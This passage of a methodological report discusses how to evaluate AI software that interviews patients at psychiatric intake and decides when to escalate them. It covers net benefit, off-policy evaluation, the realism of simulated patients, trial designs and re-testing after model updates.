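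A more informative comparison gives every policy the same number of reviews and counts the misses. Reviewing 680 of the 10,000 patients at random would miss about 186 of the 200 in need, whereas the software misses ten with the same number of reviews.

Plotting errors against the automation rate (the share of cases the software settles alone) extends this comparison to every possible workload. Such curves can cross, as with these two invented policies:

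| Reviews | Automation rate | Misses, policy A | Misses, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 80 | 60 |
| 680 | 93.2% | 10 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 4 | 15 |

A clinic with time for 200 reviews should choose B, and one with time for 680 should choose A. Researchers sometimes summarise a curve by the area under it, but this average includes automation rates that no clinic would use.

Net benefit combines misses and workload in one number, based on the threshold t at which the service considers a review worthwhile:

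net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5%, a false alert counts 1/199 as much as a true one. The table gives the results for the cohort. (Dividing them by the 10,000 patients would give the usual published form.)

| | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit, t = 0.5% | Net benefit, t = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 190 | 490 | 187.5 | 189.5 |
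| Escalate everyone | 200 | 9,800 | 150.8 | 190.2 |
| Escalate nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5%, the software is clearly better than escalating everyone, but at 0.1% a miss counts for so much that escalating everyone is slightly better, if the clinic has the staff. The formula assumes that every true alert leads to help, so a service should count a true alert only when a clinician reached the patient and could help.

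### Why old interviews can't be replayed

A developer who changes only the escalation threshold can apply the new threshold to stored transcripts and see which patients it would have escalated. This doesn't work if the developer changes how the system asks questions, because patients would have given different answers.

*Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* reports that emergency department patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases after a question that invited a "no" (such as "no thoughts of harming yourself?") and in 65% after one that invited a "yes". Clinicians may have chosen the first kind for patients who seemed safer, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But if a transcript contains a "no" to the first kind of question, a developer can't know how the patient would have answered the second.

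Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. The standard method gives each past interview a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy asks these questions / probability that the old policy asked them

The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates the new policy's result. If the old software chose at random between two wordings of one question and the new software always uses the second, half of the interviews get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0. If the policies differ in the same way at each of 20 turns, only about one interview in a million matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of about a million. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) says more generally that estimates become highly variable when the two policies differ a lot. When a language model writes its own questions,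 the same sequence of questions almost never occurs twice.

von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, set out the assumptions for medical tests. They apply to intake questions as follows:

| Assumption | Meaning at intake | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | The old policy sometimes asked similar patients the questions that the new one would ask | Not for a fixed form, or for software that always picks its top-ranked question |
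| No unobserved confounding | The choice of questions depended only on recorded information | Yes for software that sees only the transcript, doubtful for a clinician who also sees the patient |
| No direct effect | Asking a question doesn't change the facts that later questions are meant to measure | Often for a blood test, less so for a question that upsets the patient or builds trust |

Von Kleist and colleagues show that past data can't provide the estimate if the last two assumptions both fail. Both probably fail for recordings of clinicians' interviews. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) found exchanges about suicidal thoughts in only 77 of 319 recorded psychiatric outpatient visits. The recordings have no answers from the other 242 patients, and the clinicians may have decided whom to ask based on things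 the record doesn't contain.

Software logs are more useful because they can record everything that influenced the choice of question. Estimation is then possible even if questions affect later answers, but it requires strong positivity. If questions don't affect later answers, estimation needs much less data. In related work that von Kleist and colleagues cite, a method that assumed tests have no direct effect was 50 times as data-efficient. Developers of intake software can't count on this gain, because a question about suicide can change the rest of the conversation.

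A question can also look less informative than it is because it is rarely asked. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026) describe this problem for medical tests such as spinal fluid samples in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*. Suppose a service has asked few patients whether they keep tablets at home. For those who said no, the data don't show whether their risk is 0% or 20%, and both seem equally likely. A program that uses the average of 10% computes a remaining uncertainty of 0.47 bits (0 bits means certainty and 1 bit a fifty-fifty chance). But the uncertainty is 0 bits if the risk is 0% and 0.72 bits if it is 20%, for an average of 0.36. The extra 0.11 bits, which make the question look less informative, come from the lack of data. Kobayashi and colleagues remove this part from the estimate, but their method still needs positivity.

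*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) extends off-policy evaluation to old policies that involved no chance, but only for single decisions, such as which customers get a coupon. For interviews, adding some randomness from the start would be more practical. When two questions seem about equally suitable, the software can choose one at random and record the probability, while still asking every patient the mandatory safety questions. The resulting data would support estimates for small changes in questioning, but not for a completely new interviewer.

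### Simulated patients and real disclosure

A simulated patient can answer any question, including ones that no interviewer has asked a real patient. In *PCQC* (2026), a method for training medical interviewers, the interviewer proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and the simulated patient answers all of them from the same set of facts. This solves the problem of missing answers only if a real patient with those facts would have answered similarly.

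Most existing validation shows that simulated patients seem realistic to people. Reviewers rated the conversations in *VeriSim* (2026) 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average. In the Johns Hopkins pilot, one clinician found the simulated patients slightly realistic, four found them moderately realistic, and one found them very realistic. The rating form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) also covers whether the patient discloses information at a believable pace. These ratings can reveal a bad simulation, but a clinician may find it believable that a patient mentions suicidal thoughts at the first question, even if most patients with such thoughts would not.

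Other studies check the simulation against an outside source, such as clinicians' judgment. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), experienced clinicians rated the severity of virtual patients' depression. They agreed closely with each other (0.90, where 1 is perfect), but rated the depression as somewhat more severe than the developers had specified. If simulated patients describe their symptoms too vividly, tests that use them will overestimate how well software detects danger.

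*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors because privacy rules make real conversations hard to obtain. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* also uses an actor, partly because regulations would have prohibited sending real transcripts to commercial models. But actors also follow a script or briefing, and an actor playing a suicidal patient risks nothing by disclosing suicidal thoughts.

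The most relevant comparison of simulated patients with real people so far is *The Average Patient* (2026), which compares their answers to each item on the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires when their total scores are the same. It finds a deviation that the distribution of total scores does not reveal. This matters for triage because a PHQ-9 total of 14 can include any answer to item 9, on suicidal thoughts, so a simulation can produce realistic totals and still be wrong about who reports such thoughts.

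Using one model family as simulated patient, interviewer and judge, as Gui and colleagues did with GPT-4o, adds another bias. If the patient hints at despair in a phrase typical of GPT-4o, a GPT-4o interviewer may recognise it more easily than a real patient's wording, and a GPT-4o judge may interpret it the same way. Developers can check the judge against human raters. *VeriSim* did this with Claude Opus 4.5, whose agreement with the raters was only 0.05 to 0.06 points below their agreement with each other. But even if the judge is reliable, the patient may be unrealistic. Running the same interviewers with patients from several model families would show whether the interviewers' ranking depends on the patient's model family, although the models may still share mistakes because they learned from similar text.

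Shi and colleagues propose validating simulated patients' disclosure against real cases, grouped by presenting concern and type of patient. Researchers could give a simulated patient the facts of a consenting real patient, ask the questions from that patient's interview and compare the answers. They could also test whether simulated patients respond to wording as real ones do, for example whether they disclose less when a question invites a "no". The decisive test for choosing software is whether the interviewers that do best with simulated patients also do best with real ones. The simulator that Shi and colleagues adapted has passed a similar test for research interviews, where its scores for interviewer behaviour correlated at 0.96 with those from real interviews. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this for psychiatric intake.

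### From simulation to a trial

Since each kind of study leaves something open, a service needs several, roughly in this order:

| Study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures on known dangers, without risk to anyone | Whether real patients would answer in the same way |
| Test on past records | How well the software judges real cases | What other questions would have revealed |
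| Silent running beside clinicians | Misses, because a clinician assesses every patient | What happens after an alert |
| Supervised use | Contact rates, workload and patients' reactions | Rare failures and unsupervised use |
| Cluster trial | Whether the policy helps patients overall | Which part of it made the difference |

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* is an example of a test on past records. It used real triage notes from one hospital, and a language model that could look up guidelines and similar cases agreed with an expert consensus about as closely as expert nurses did. The nurses who wrote the notes had already decided what to ask, so the test does not measure how well the model would interview patients.

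In silent running, the software interviews patients but its decisions have no effect, and a clinician who hasn't seen those decisions also interviews every patient. This avoids verification bias. If 2% of patients need an expert, 10,000 intakes would include about 200 such patients, enough to measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about three percentage points. The extra work is modest if the clinic would have interviewed all these patients anyway. However, the first interview can affect the second, because a patient who has just told the software about suicidal thoughts may find it easier, or more tiresome, to describe them again. Researchers could randomise the order. They also need a rule for when to intervene, since no one can ignore a patient who tells the software about a plan to attempt suicide that night.

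Supervised use tests an escalation policy where its decisions have real consequences, but usually with few patients. In the Boston study of AMIE, no physician had to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that no patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test how AMIE handles emergencies in practice.

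A trial of an escalation policy should randomise clinics or clinicians rather than individual patients. If patients under different policies shared a clinic, a policy with many false alarms would lengthen the queue for everyone, and this harm would not show up as a difference between the groups. Cluster trials need more patients because patients of the same clinic resemble each other. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial of language-model advice for clinicians, randomised 103 clusters and analysed 9,347 encounters, or about 91 per cluster. If the correlation within clusters were 0.02, these encounters would provide only as much information as about 9,347 / (1 + 90 × 0.02), or 3,300, independent ones.

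The choice of outcome also determines how large the trial must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from ten misses per 10,000 patients to five, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each arm, even without clustering. If the outcome is instead the share of patients in need whom an expert assesses in time, detecting an increase from 60% to 75% would take about 150 such patients per arm, or 7,500 intakes. For either outcome, researchers have to look for patients in need by the same method in both arms. If they relied on the alerts, the arm with more alerts would appear to have more patients in need.

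No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised patients or clinics to different rules for escalating intake cases. The closest is Walsh and colleagues' trial of suicide alerts, which randomised how clinicians received an alert. The same statistical model chose the patients in both groups, so the trial can't show who should be flagged. Clinicians documented a risk assessment in 22% of encounters with a pop-up alert, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier, but that comparison was not randomised. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a patient-facing chatbot, which, according to Lange and colleagues, measured efficacy and performance rather than safety after deployment.

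Two guidelines help readers judge such studies. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, including supervised use, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that use large language models. Both are reporting standards, so a study can follow them completely and still show that the software is unsafe, or be too small to support a conclusion.

### When an update voids the results

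Like Lin, Shi and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation after every major change of model, prompt or workflow. How much a service has to repeat depends on which step of the escalation changed:

| What changed | What the service can reuse | What it has to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' hours or how they contact patients | Results on questioning and detection | Contact rates and waiting times |
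| The threshold | Scores, transcripts and clinicians' assessments | Workload and how carefully clinicians review |
| The model that reads the transcripts | Transcripts and clinicians' assessments | All of the software's decisions |
| The model or prompt that asks the questions | The test procedure | Everything from the interview onwards |

If the service changes only the reading model, it can run both versions on the same transcripts and assess the patients whom only one version flags. Suppose there are 200 such patients among the 10,000. Of the 120 flagged only by the new version, six need an expert, and of the 80 flagged only by the old version, two do. The new version therefore finds four more patients who need an expert, 194 instead of 190. This comparison requires only 200 assessments and avoids verification bias, but it doesn't show how many patients both versions miss.

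A revised escalation policy needs to be tested on more than the cases that went wrong. After revising the crisis instructions, the jAImes team reran the conversation in which the chatbot had offered no crisis contacts, and the new version responded as intended. Lange and colleagues note that this confirms only that one failure was fixed, especially since other parts of the system had changed too.

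The configuration stayed fixed for the 129 days of the study, but two of its components were replaced at the first maintenance afterwards, and model providers retire models on their own schedule. A service that audits 500 patients a year would need six years to reach the 3,000 audits required for a limit of 1 in 1,000, and would probably change its model several times in that period. It could combine the audits of all versions if they missed patients at similar rates, but checking this would take as many audits again. Researchers have no accepted rule for how much the evidence about an old version counts for a new one.
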